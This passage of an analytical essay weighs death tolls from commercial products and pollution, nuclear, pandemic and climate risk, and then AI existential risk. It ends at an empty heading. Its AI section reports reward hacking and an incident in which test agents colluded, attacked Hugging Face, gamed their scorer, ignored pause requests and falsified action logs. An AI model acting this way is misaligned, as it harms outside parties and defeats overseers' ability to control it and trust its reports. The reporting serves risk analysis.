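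They also give a much higher figure of 33 million deaths, or 58% of all deaths, by adding 11 million from unhealthy diets, over 10 million from fossil-fuel pollution, 9 million from tobacco and 3 million from alcohol. That sum is not credible as a count of people. *Global, regional, and national comparative risk assessment*, an earlier edition of the same burden study, attributed 34.1 million deaths in 2017 to all 84 of its risks and risk groups combined, including high blood pressure and unsafe water. Four products can hardly account for nearly as many. The sum counts a smoker with a poor diet and heart disease more than once, and "unhealthy diets" also covers people who eat too little fruit.

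The 19 million figure is more careful, but it is easy to misread because linking a death to a product does not show that a company's conduct caused it. People brewed alcohol long before drinks companies existed, and coal also powers hospitals. Jankhotkaew, Kosinska and colleagues (2026) nevertheless write in *Commercial determinants of health; accentuating positive, curtailing negative impacts* that the four products "caused" about a third of global deaths. *How commerce influences health and oral health* reports a lower estimate of 24.5% for WHO's European region, even though that estimate includes workplace hazards. It also notes that commerce supplies better dental materials and toothpaste. *Commercial determinants of health*, a review of German research, observes that Gilmore and colleagues define their subject neutrally but then describe a "pathological" system.

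Gilmore and colleagues have a reasonable answer to the complaint about causes. Companies lobby against the taxes and restrictions that would reduce the deaths, so they are partly responsible for the absence of better rules. This raises the question of how many of the deaths better rules would prevent, which the 19 million figure was not meant to measure.

### Leaded petrol from start to finish

The historical record on leaded petrol is complete enough to show what its makers knew and what better regulation achieved. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped engine knocking, which wastes power and damages the engine. Ethanol also worked, but no company could control its supply with a patent.

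The makers knew that lead was poisonous. Midgley took leave in 1923 to recover from lead poisoning, and in October 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died after severe delirium. The makers suspended sales in 1925. The next year, a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General found no good grounds for a ban, although it called for further study. For the next four decades, the public depended for its information on the industry, which had the most to lose from a ban. The industry paid for most of the research, and its chief medical adviser, Robert Kehoe, maintained that the body could cope with the amounts of lead people ordinarily absorbed.

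In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that Americans had far more lead in their bodies than was natural. American regulators began to restrict lead in petrol in the 1970s, partly because it ruined the catalytic converters that new cars needed to meet limits on other pollutants. Between the late 1970s and about 1990, the average lead level in Americans' blood fell by more than three-quarters. The United States completed its ban on leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

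A 2022 study by McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimated that childhood lead exposure had also lowered the IQs of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, an average of nearly three each. The UN Environment Programme credits the worldwide phase-out of leaded gasoline with preventing more than 1.2 million early deaths a year, though this is a rough figure extrapolated from a few countries. The case that deaths from leaded gasoline were avoidable is unusually strong, because refiners could have made good fuel without lead for at most a few cents more a gallon.

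### From attributed deaths to avoidable ones

Few causes of death are as separable as leaded petrol, so the rows of the table cannot simply be added. Consider chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a progressive illness of the lungs. The Health Effects Institute links half the deaths from it to air pollution. If smoking also accounted for half, adding the two would leave no deaths for any other cause. When two risks act independently and account for shares *a* and *b*, together they account for

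1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*),

which here is 75%. In the remaining overlap, removing either cause would have prevented the death. The institute's own three kinds of air pollution add up to 8.17 million deaths, more than its total of 7.9 million, for the same sort of reason.

Mislabeled death tolls add to the confusion. The headline of Down To Earth's *Air pollution killing nine million a year as warming worsens air quality* attributes the deaths to air pollution, but the UN report behind the story attributes them to environmental pollution in general.

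The larger difficulty is choosing what to compare these deaths against. The Max Planck Institute for Chemistry implies that 5.13 million is 82% of the deaths that controlling all man-made emissions would avert. That would put the total averted at about 6.3 million of the 8.34 million deaths from outdoor air pollution, leaving some 2 million caused by desert dust and other natural sources. The 5.13 million figure also assumes that the world stops burning fossil fuels. A country that switched off its coal plants without replacing them would lose electricity on which other lives depend. BMJ Group's *New estimates suggest that phasing out fossil fuels might have a greater* (2023) reports that commentators who agreed with the study about the need for clean energy still wanted more research into the effects of the replacement technologies.

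A fair count therefore compares present institutions with ones that some country has actually run. Some improvement is already happening under imperfect institutions. The Pulse of NH's *Climate change is a 'global health emergency' and the harms are accelerating* reports that the cleaner air that followed the growth of renewable energy prevented an estimated 323,000 deaths a year in dozens of countries, though pollution rose elsewhere.

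### What the same institutions have achieved

Markets and states have also saved lives on a scale comparable to these tolls. The United Nations estimates that the number of children dying before the age of five fell from about 94 per 1,000 births in 1990 to 37 in 2023. With roughly 130 million births a year, the 1990 rate would mean about 7.4 million more deaths of young children every year than the 2023 rate. Companies developed and made many of the vaccines and medicines responsible for the decline, while governments and donors paid for most of their distribution. The number of people living on less than $3 a day, the World Bank's line for extreme poverty, fell from about 2.3 billion in 1990 to about 0.8 billion in 2025. China's market reforms account for a large part of that fall.

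It would be a mistake to subtract these benefits from the harms. A vaccine programme does not clean a polluted river, and a society can sometimes remove a harm while keeping the benefit that came with it, as Americans did when they gave up leaded petrol but kept their cars. The benefits do limit which reforms are worth having, since a rule that cut pollution by halting growth in poor countries could cause more deaths than it prevented.

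Institutions can also sometimes correct a failure. Midgley, the engineer behind leaded petrol, led the team that introduced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as refrigerants in the late 1920s. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later. Every UN member state has since joined, and the treaty has eliminated about 99% of the production and use of the substances it controls. Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066.

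The incentives to control CFCs were much better than the fish farmers' incentives to filter their waste. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated at the time that controls would cost the country $21 billion and bring benefits of $1,373 billion even if it acted alone. The United States was like a fish farmer whose filter cost less than he lost to his own waste, so it had reason to act whatever other countries did and was not in a prisoner's dilemma. A handful of companies made most of the CFCs, and DuPont, the largest, came to support controls once it expected to sell substitutes.

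The treaty also gave countries that lacked such reasons an incentive to join. It restricted trade in CFCs with non-members, so staying out brought little advantage, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. Fossil fuels are harder to control in nearly every respect. They supply over 80% of the world's energy, and many countries produce them. Estado de Minas reports that ten governments spent more on subsidising them than on public health care in 2024.

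### A low and a high yearly figure

The death tolls and the precedents together allow an estimate of how many deaths better institutions could prevent each year. For air pollution, the low estimate starts from the Lancet Countdown's 2.7 million deaths from fossil fuels and assumes a 40% cut, roughly China's reduction in fine particles in the decade after 2013. The high estimate starts from Lelieveld and colleagues' 5.1 million and assumes a two-thirds cut, about the fall in the United States since 1970.

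For tobacco, the low figure is 27% of 7 million deaths, because the world's rate of tobacco use fell by 27% between 2010 and 2024. The high figure is 73% of 7.7 million deaths, based on the fall in smoking among American adults between 1965 and 2022. For resistant infection, the low figure is about 0.4 million deaths a year, because Naghavi and colleagues forecast that new drugs would save 11.1 million people over 26 years. Their forecast for better care works out at 3.5 million people saved a year, but much of that has little to do with resistance, so the high figure is limited to the 1.1 million deaths that resistance itself causes.

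| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil-fuel air pollution | 2.7 million × 40% = 1.1 million | 5.1 million × 67% = 3.4 million |
| Tobacco | 7.0 million × 27% = 1.9 million | 7.7 million × 73% = 5.6 million |
| Resistant infection | 0.4 million | 1.1 million |
| Sum | 3.4 million | 10.1 million |
| After removing 10% for overlap | 3.1 million | 9.1 million |

A defensible range is therefore about 3 to 9 million avoidable deaths a year, well below the 19 or 20 million of the Lancet series. The percentages are judgements. Deaths do not fall exactly in proportion to pollution, and when people give up smoking, the death rate falls only over the following decades. The 10% for overlap is a rough allowance, mainly for the heart and lung diseases that both tobacco and dirty air cause.

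The figures would be higher if they also included alcohol, diet, the lead still in paint and pipes, wars, and the roughly 370,000 deaths a year from heat that the Lancet Countdown attributes to climate change. The range covers only continuing harm, not disasters such as nuclear war or extreme warming. Excluding smokers, on the view that they are responsible for their own deaths, would lower the range most. Counting only the 1.6 million non-smokers would reduce the low figure to about 1.7 million.

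## Whether institutional failure could end civilisation

Nine million avoidable deaths a year, the top of the range for pollution, tobacco and resistant infection, is about 0.1% of the world's population. The population still grows by roughly 70 million a year, so harm on this scale could continue for centuries without threatening civilisation. Anyone who thinks institutions pose an existential risk has to show that institutions make a far larger or irreversible disaster likely. Apart from AI, the main candidates are nuclear war, pandemics and severe climate change.

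Most discussions start from two sets of estimates. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the total chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in six, AI included. In a passage quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, he asks readers to treat each figure as an order of magnitude. The other set comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose results were published in 2023. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the tournament brought together experts on the various risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They argued for months and were offered money for persuading others, but few changed their minds. The median superforecaster gave a 9% chance of catastrophe and a 1% chance of extinction by 2100, while the median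 expert gave 20% and 6%.

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall to fewer than 5,000 people. Ord's figures run to 2120 and also cover disasters that leave survivors with no prospect of recovery, so they should be somewhat higher than the tournament's extinction figures. The table's climate figure comes from EA Crux Project's *Toby Ord*, and the rest come from Hadshar, whose comparison has no tournament estimate for climate change.

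| | Ord (2020): existential catastrophe by 2120 | Superforecasters: catastrophe by 2100 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 4% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pandemic | 3.3% | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Natural pandemic | 0.01% | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Climate change | 0.1% | – | – |

### Nuclear war

The arms race is the institutional failure that could lead to nuclear war. The distrust that drives it also leads states to keep missiles ready to fire within minutes, since an enemy's first strike might destroy any still on the ground. States therefore have very little time to check whether a warning of an attack is real.

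On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in a bunker near Moscow, had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. Relations were unusually bad because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board earlier that month. Petrov reported a false alarm because he did not trust the new system and reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for the flare of rockets. His superiors later reprimanded him for failing to keep his log up to date.

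It is hard to know how close this came to war. Petrov controlled no missiles, and Soviet leaders might have waited for radar to confirm the attack. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* describes how some tournament participants tried to count such incidents and estimate the chance that each would lead to war. The overall risk depends heavily on that chance. Ten incidents with a 1% chance each imply a 10% risk of at least one war, while ten with a 10% chance each imply 65%.

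A war would have to do more than destroy cities to end civilisation. It would most likely do so through *nuclear winter*, in which soot from burning cities rises into the stratosphere, blocks sunlight and ruins harvests for years. A 2022 study by Xia and colleagues estimated that the famine after a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people. Such estimates come from models that nobody can test, and they depend on how much burns and how high the soot rises. Some forecasters in the tournament thought a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that even a global war would.

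Even a severe nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. *The Extinction Tournament* points to people in bunkers and on remote islands, and Ord writes in *The Precipice Revisited* that scientists know of no way an all-out war with current arsenals would lead to human extinction. Dividing the tournament's forecasts for extinction by those for catastrophe gives a rough estimate of how likely each group thought a nuclear catastrophe was to lead to extinction. The result is about one in 54 for superforecasters and one in 15 for nuclear experts, who put the chance of extinction at 0.55% and of catastrophe at 8%. The two groups therefore disagreed more about whether a catastrophe would lead to extinction than about whether one would happen.

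In a newer survey about a smaller disaster, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster 1%. The survey also provides the most direct evidence that much of the risk is institutional. The median expert thought that six feasible policies would together halve the risk. The two most popular were a secure communications network linking the leaders of nuclear states, and reviews in which each state looks for ways its weapons might be used by accident. Yet the experts gave each only a 15% chance of adoption. They raised their estimates to 25% and 30%, respectively, if each policy had $500 million in funding.

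Ord now thinks the nuclear risk has grown. In 2020 he described war between great powers within the decade as almost unthinkable, but Russia's invasion of Ukraine two years later brought nuclear powers much closer to such a war. He also expected arsenals to grow after the last treaty limiting American and Russian warheads expired. The MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and disarmament, withdrew from the field.

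### Pandemics

Preparing for pandemics creates a positive externality. A country that detects an outbreak early protects everyone else, who pay nothing for it, so each government has reason to spend too little. A laboratory that makes a virus more dangerous to study it creates a negative externality, since a leak would mostly harm people elsewhere. Ord notes that credible investigations are about evenly split on whether Covid came from a laboratory. He adds that British spending on defence against the next pandemic was disappointing from the start and American spending was worse, although many people in biosecurity had expected governments to overspend and then lose interest.

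Humanity's long survival limits how dangerous natural pandemics can be. Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If natural disasters of all kinds had a chance *r* of wiping it out in each century, the chance of lasting this long would be

(1 − *r*)<sup>2,000</sup>.

If *r* is 0.2%, that is less than 2%, so the true risk is probably lower. Travel now spreads disease faster than it did for most of that period, but medicine is also far better. No such record exists for engineered pathogens. Evolution does not select viruses for killing everyone, whereas a designer could try to combine high lethality with easy spread and a long delay before symptoms. A state weapons programme, a terrorist group or an accident could then release the result.

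Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics is 330 times the superforecasters' figure for extinction. His broader definition explains some of the gap, but hardly all. The superforecasters also gave this figure less thought than the others. The organisers' funders worried about spreading dangerous ideas, so participants answered this question once, in a survey after the tournament, without the usual debate.

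Ord's later assessment is mixed. AI and cheaper biotechnology are increasing the number of people who could make a dangerous pathogen. But scientists produced several Covid vaccines within a year, when experts had expected it to take at least two. Ord is also hopeful about sequencing all the genetic material in wastewater to detect unknown viruses, and about cleaning indoor air with filters and ultraviolet lamps. These methods would work against new pathogens and require little from the public.

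### How far to trust the estimates

Forecasts of events this rare can vary enormously. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying in the following month from a Russian nuclear weapon exploding over London. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) reports that their answers ranged from 0.000000005% to 0.02%, a four-million-fold difference. Estimates can also depend on the answer format. A reader's comment on the tournament's results notes that members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds instead of percentages. Experts and superforecasters are probably less affected by the format, but nobody has shown by how much.

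Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* finds almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the tournament's first 38 settled questions and their views on long-term risk, so short-term accuracy does not show whose long-term estimates to believe. The experts were also an unusual group. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes existential risk very seriously, compared with 9% of superforecasters. The estimates are therefore better evidence of how the dangers rank than of how large they are, and even the ranking is uncertain. Ord ranks engineered pandemics far above nuclear war, while the superforecasters consider nuclear war the likelier cause of extinction.

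### Climate change as a direct threat and as a risk factor

Emissions are an externality whose harm is spread across billions of people, and their worst effects arrive after today's leaders have left office. In *The Era of Global Risk* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), the astronomer Martin Rees argues that politicians prepare for floods and terrorism because these are local and could happen soon, but have little incentive to deal with slow, global threats unless voters demand it.

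Warming depends on how much carbon people emit and how strongly the climate responds, and Ord thinks the outlook for both has improved since he wrote his book. Emissions are well below the worst of the standard scenarios, on which many dire predictions relied. The climate's response is usually measured by *climate sensitivity*, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The UN's climate panel used to give a likely range of 1.5°C to 4.5°C, with about a one-in-six chance of a higher value. It now gives a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C and a 95% chance that the value is below 5°C. Ord points out that lower emissions are partly an achievement of climate policy, whereas the narrower range means the danger was never as great as scientists had feared.

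Researchers who think climate change is unlikely to cause extinction directly argue that even extreme warming would leave large areas where people could live and grow food. John Halstead, who reviewed the question at length in 2022, struggled to build a model that put the direct risk above 1 in 100,000. But warming can also damage harvests in several regions at once, drive people across borders and cause conflict between states over water. Any of these could make a nuclear war more likely or a pandemic harder to contain, so many of the same researchers treat climate change as a serious risk factor.

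Williams and colleagues give an example of how much a risk factor can contribute. Their median expert saw a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk of nuclear catastrophe. If the overall risk is 5% and the risk after an invasion is 10%, the risk without one must be

(5% − 0.25 × 10%) / 0.75 = 3.3%.

The possibility of an invasion would thus account for about a third of the danger. Nobody has comparable figures for warming, but even a small indirect effect could outweigh the direct one. Ord's estimates for nuclear war and engineered pandemics add up to about 3.4%. If warming had raised them by only a tenth, it would have added about 0.3 percentage points, three times his estimate of the direct risk from climate change.

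Critics think the low direct estimates reflect a lack of research. "Climate Endgame" (2022), by Luke Kemp of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and ten colleagues, argued that scientists had neglected warming above 3°C, and that several individually survivable disasters might be unsurvivable together. Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie replied that studies already rely too heavily on implausibly high emissions. Both complaints can be right, since researchers can assume extreme emissions without examining how societies would break down. If few researchers have looked for a route to extinction, the fact that none is known is only weak evidence of safety.

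People also often cite *planetary boundaries* to argue for a higher estimate. Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed them in 2009 as safe limits for nine processes, including climate change, loss of species, fresh water use and the flow of nitrogen and phosphorus from fertiliser. A 2025 assessment found that humanity had crossed seven of them. The ozone layer is within its limit, largely because of the Montreal Protocol. A boundary marks the edge of what its proposers consider safe, so crossing one does not mean that collapse will follow. Carbon dioxide, for example, passed its limit of 350 parts per million in the late 1980s. Critics add that some of the nine, such as land use, are collections of regional problems with no known global threshold. The framework supports concern about several kinds of damage at once, but it gives no probability of catastrophe.

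### Kemp on past collapses

In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), a history of societal collapse, Kemp argues that large hierarchical societies, which he calls "Goliaths", grow where rulers can seize stored food, monopolise weapons and prevent people from leaving. His data, described in Wismayer's *Humanity's Endgame*, cover the lifespans of some 300 states over five thousand years. In these data, the risk that a state will end rises over its first 200 years and then stays high. Kemp finds signs of growing inequality before almost every decline, such as bigger differences between houses or richer graves. At Çatalhöyük, an early town in what is now Turkey, economists estimate that a standard measure of inequality doubled within three centuries, and people abandoned the town a few centuries later. Kemp attributes collapse to elites who extract more and more until rebellion or an outside shock arrives,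 and whose need to hold on to power leaves them unable to cope with it.

The pattern is suggestive, but a list of collapses cannot establish it, because inequality also rose in many states that lasted for centuries. One would have to compare the two groups to know how well rising inequality predicts collapse. The end of a state is also a much smaller event than the end of a civilisation. When the Soviet Union ended in 1991, most of its people carried on living in the same towns. Kemp himself emphasises that ordinary people often benefited from a collapse. People in the Mediterranean began to grow taller again after Rome's decline, and in Somalia maternal mortality fell by 30% in the decade after the government collapsed in 1991.

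He thinks a global collapse would be different. Farmers who left a failing kingdom could feed themselves, while most people now depend on fuel, fertiliser and electricity from far away, and some states have nuclear weapons. These are good reasons to expect a worse outcome, but they are also reasons to doubt that past collapses are a good guide to a global one. Trade spreads shocks, but it also lets a country whose harvest fails buy food abroad, which few ancient states could do on any scale. There has only been one global industrial society, and it has not collapsed. History can therefore help to identify its weaknesses, but the 200-year pattern does not give a usable probability that it will fall.

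Kemp also argues that a small number of competing corporations and militaries create most catastrophic risk. The Great Simplification's *Existential Risks*, the notes to a podcast interview with him, puts the American and Russian share of the world's nuclear weapons at about 88% and the ten largest emitters' share of emissions at over two-thirds. The claim is convincing for nuclear weapons. It is weaker for emissions, because the largest emitters are countries with billions of inhabitants who use the energy, and weaker still for natural pandemics, which can start on any farm. Nuclear weapons are also held by states, not companies, so they are better evidence of the danger of military rivalry than of markets. Concentration also has an advantage, because an agreement among a few parties may be enough to control the risk, as with CFCs.

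Kemp's main remedy is to hand dangerous decisions to juries of randomly chosen citizens. He believes that a hundred Americans would almost certainly have refused to allow the first atomic test in July 1945, because Germany had surrendered and some physicists had raised the possibility that it would ignite the atmosphere. In a Gallup poll that August, 85% of Americans approved of the atomic bombing of Japanese cities. A jury that had heard from the physicists might still have refused the test, but Kemp's confidence seems misplaced.

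### Schmachtenberger and the metacrisis

Daniel Schmachtenberger, an American writer on global risk, goes further than Kemp and traces nuclear war, ecological damage and dangerous AI to common roots. He and others call this predicament the *metacrisis*. *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism* (Schmachtenberger and Hagens, 2023) presents his central argument, that competition forces societies to adopt powerful technology. He imagines an early people who revere the buffalo and refuse to yoke and whip animals to pull a plough. Their neighbours accept the plough, grow more food, raise more children and eventually displace them. Well-meaning organisations face a similar problem. An agency whose budget depends on feeding more people will favour fertilisers that raise this year's harvest, even if they ruin the soil and kill life in the sea.

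*Metacrisis as a Framework for AI Governance* describes two futures that Schmachtenberger thinks this could lead to, a chain of disasters that nobody can coordinate to prevent or a surveillance state that prevents them by force. He wants a "third attractor", in which better democratic decision-making solves the coordination problems without concentrating power. This part of the theory is useful in practice because a measure against one danger can increase another. For example, monitoring every biology laboratory in the world would make an engineered pandemic less likely but a global police state easier to build.

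A theory of common roots should also make predictions that could turn out wrong. If competition makes every advantageous technology compulsory, states should not be able to give one up. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. South Africa built a small arsenal and dismantled it, and the world's stockpile has fallen by more than four-fifths since 1986. A defender could correctly answer that many countries without nuclear weapons rely on the protection of an ally that has them. But if the theory's supporters explain every case of restraint by deciding that the technology offered no real advantage, they are only redescribing what happened.

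If the dangers have common roots, they should also rise and fall together, unless something specific to one of them intervenes. Ord's review covers about five years in which climate risk fell, nuclear risk rose and the outlook for pandemics was mixed. Five years is a short test, and some of the fall in climate risk came from better knowledge. Still, policy reduced expected emissions while relations between nuclear powers were getting worse, so progress on one problem was possible without fixing the whole system. In the tournament, participants who rated one risk highly tended to rate the others highly too, but this could reflect their temperament as easily as a shared cause.

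Some of the historical evidence is also shaky. *Metacrisis as a Framework for AI Governance* lists Easter Island among Schmachtenberger's examples of societies that destroyed themselves by damaging their environment. Wismayer, in a sympathetic account of Kemp's work, reports that researchers have debunked that story.

The claim that AI accelerates the other dangers is easier to test, because it doesn't require them to share a single root cause. Nate Hagens, who hosts the conversation with Schmachtenberger, expects AI to make extraction and production more efficient and so increase total energy use, as efficiency sometimes does when it lowers prices. That is an empirical question, since AI could also make clean energy cheaper. The biological risk has at least been forecast. In a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic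 that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% once AI models could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. The experts thought that safeguards on the models, combined with mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, would bring it back down to 0.4%.

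## Estimating the risk from AI itself

Ord and the tournament's superforecasters disagreed about most dangers, but both ranked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at one in ten, which is more than half of his total estimate of one in six. No AI system has come close to causing such a disaster, so estimates like his depend on an argument about what future systems would do.

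### Four steps from good intentions to catastrophe

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, set out the usual argument in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) in order to list its gaps. Slightly rearranged, it has four steps:

1. Developers build systems that are more capable than people.
2. Training does not reliably give those systems the goals their developers intend.
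3. Almost any goal gives a system that pursues it consistently a reason to gain resources and avoid being switched off.
4. By the time people notice the error, they may be unable to reverse it.

Grace gives the example of a company that tells an advanced system to maximise revenue and nothing else. The company does well for a while. Once the system has gathered enough influence, it can raise revenue in ways that plainly harm society, even though nobody wanted that result.

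The conclusion is true only if all four steps are, so modest disagreements about each step produce large disagreements about the conclusion. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the conclusion about a 41% chance (0.8<sup>4</sup>), compared with about 6% for someone who gives each step 50%.

There is good evidence for the trend behind the first step, but none yet that the trend will go as far as that step requires. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. The figure was under four minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at least 16 hours for a model tested in March 2026, which is close to the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. Some experimental systems can also propose and test changes to themselves, including ones that help them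 make further changes. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cautions that such results do not demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence.

There is also direct evidence for the second step. Developers call it *reward hacking* when a model earns a high score in training in a way they did not intend. A program trained on a boat-racing game learned to circle round collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race. GPT-4o's flattery had a similar origin. These cases show that training can produce unwanted behaviour, but not whether a model has anything as stable as a goal of its own.

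The third step is mostly theoretical. It follows fairly easily for an ideal agent that always does whatever best serves a fixed objective, but whether real systems resemble that ideal is an empirical question. The fourth step is conjecture. Grace describes two ways it could happen. A system might quickly overwhelm people through superior technology and strategy, or many systems might slowly accumulate more power and resources than people have.

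### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software, with weaker safeguards than its products have. The tests used thousands of *agents*, which are running copies of a model that can take actions on a computer over many steps. Each agent had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden code as proof. Some of the tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that agents stuck on those tasks caused most of the trouble.

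OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. These counts come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a safety organisation, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, another safety organisation. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI and took no payment from it.

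Many of the agents had already obtained the hidden codes by cheating. Models of this kind write out their reasoning before they act, and this reasoning shows that the agents expected the scoring program to check how they had got the codes. They seem to have carried out the attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's scorer did not check how they had got the codes, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

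The incident strongly supports the second step, because the model had information about what its developers wanted and did something else. No one had told the agents to attack another company, and they often acknowledged in their reasoning that doing so was outside the task and unethical. OpenAI also found that elaborate cheating and unauthorised contact between agents both became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training then reinforced the cheating.

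The evidence on the third step is mixed. Some agents abandoned their own tasks and began collecting access and information that might later help the group, as the theory predicts. But others volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail, and several crashed or ended their own runs to get information for the rest. That does not look like a strong drive to keep running, although a system devoted to the group's success might behave the same way. The agents also interfered with each other, ignored requests to pause and sometimes came into open conflict.

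The incident provides little evidence about the fourth step, because people regained control. Hugging Face contained the breach, and OpenAI stopped the tests and isolated the model. But OpenAI's monitoring did not raise the alarm until 19 July, eleven days after the agents started the message board they used to plan the attack. Agents falsified parts of the record of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated. All the cases they saw were small, and the agents' written reasoning about falsification concerned only the automated scorer, not human overseers.

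Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI found no malicious intent, and quotes a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This offers limited reassurance because the argument for catastrophe doesn't require malice. But the incident also doesn't show that extinction is near. The agents were only trying to pass a test, and breaking into companies is far easier than defeating every human attempt to stop them.

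The failure was also partly organizational. An internal team at OpenAI had noticed agents using a message board in late May, but the managers who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant that was. It is unclear whether commercial pressure contributed, and the independent inquiry did not cover OpenAI's own investigation process. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks that to find the causes, outsiders would need to run the models themselves, interview staff and, ideally, retrain models with parts of the data removed.

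OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators agrees, writing personally in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, and adds that it may be the last such warning. The July evidence cannot confirm this because it is a prediction about later systems.

### What researchers and forecasters estimate

AI Impacts has surveyed machine-learning researchers since 2016. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe the third round, from 2023. The group collected answers for a fourth round in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). In both rounds, AI Impacts asked researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This includes outcomes in which everyone survives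 but people permanently lose control of their future.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives more recent figures. In May and June 2026, the institute asked a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about a catastrophe directly caused by AI. It described a slow scenario, in which AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030.

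Several current and former researchers at leading laboratories have also given personal estimates. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* includes estimates from Evan Hubinger (head of alignment at Anthropic), Geoffrey Irving (formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind), and Marcus Williams (OpenAI). SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* includes one from Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who considers it absurdly high.

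| Who answered | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament: AI specialists and superforecasters | AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100 | Medians of 3% and 0.38% |
| The same groups | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | Medians of 12% and 2.1% |
| AI Impacts, 2023: 1,321 researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
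| AI Impacts, December 2024: 1,580 researchers in the whole survey | The same | Median 10%, mean 18.3%; middle half of answers from 1% to 25% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026: AI experts | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| Hubinger | Extinction within a decade | Over 10% |
| Nanda | Extinction, no date | At least 10% |
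| Irving | Extinction, no date | About 50% |
| Williams | Extinction within three years, with no regulation or coordinated slowdown | 70% |

The institute's panel also gave the most direct comparison between AI and other dangers. The median expert attributes about two-thirds of this century's risk of global catastrophe to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. Some forecasters warned that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that one without it is hard to imagine, which would make it hard to separate the risk from AI from other risks and compare them.

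Estimates are much higher when the threshold for harm is lower. The same panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks over the following five years. The experts gave 18 of these risks more than a 10% chance of a "catastrophic" outcome, but a financial loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as one. Two of the five risks they expected to do the most severe harm, competitive dynamics and the centralisation of power, are largely institutional.

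### Why these numbers are weak evidence

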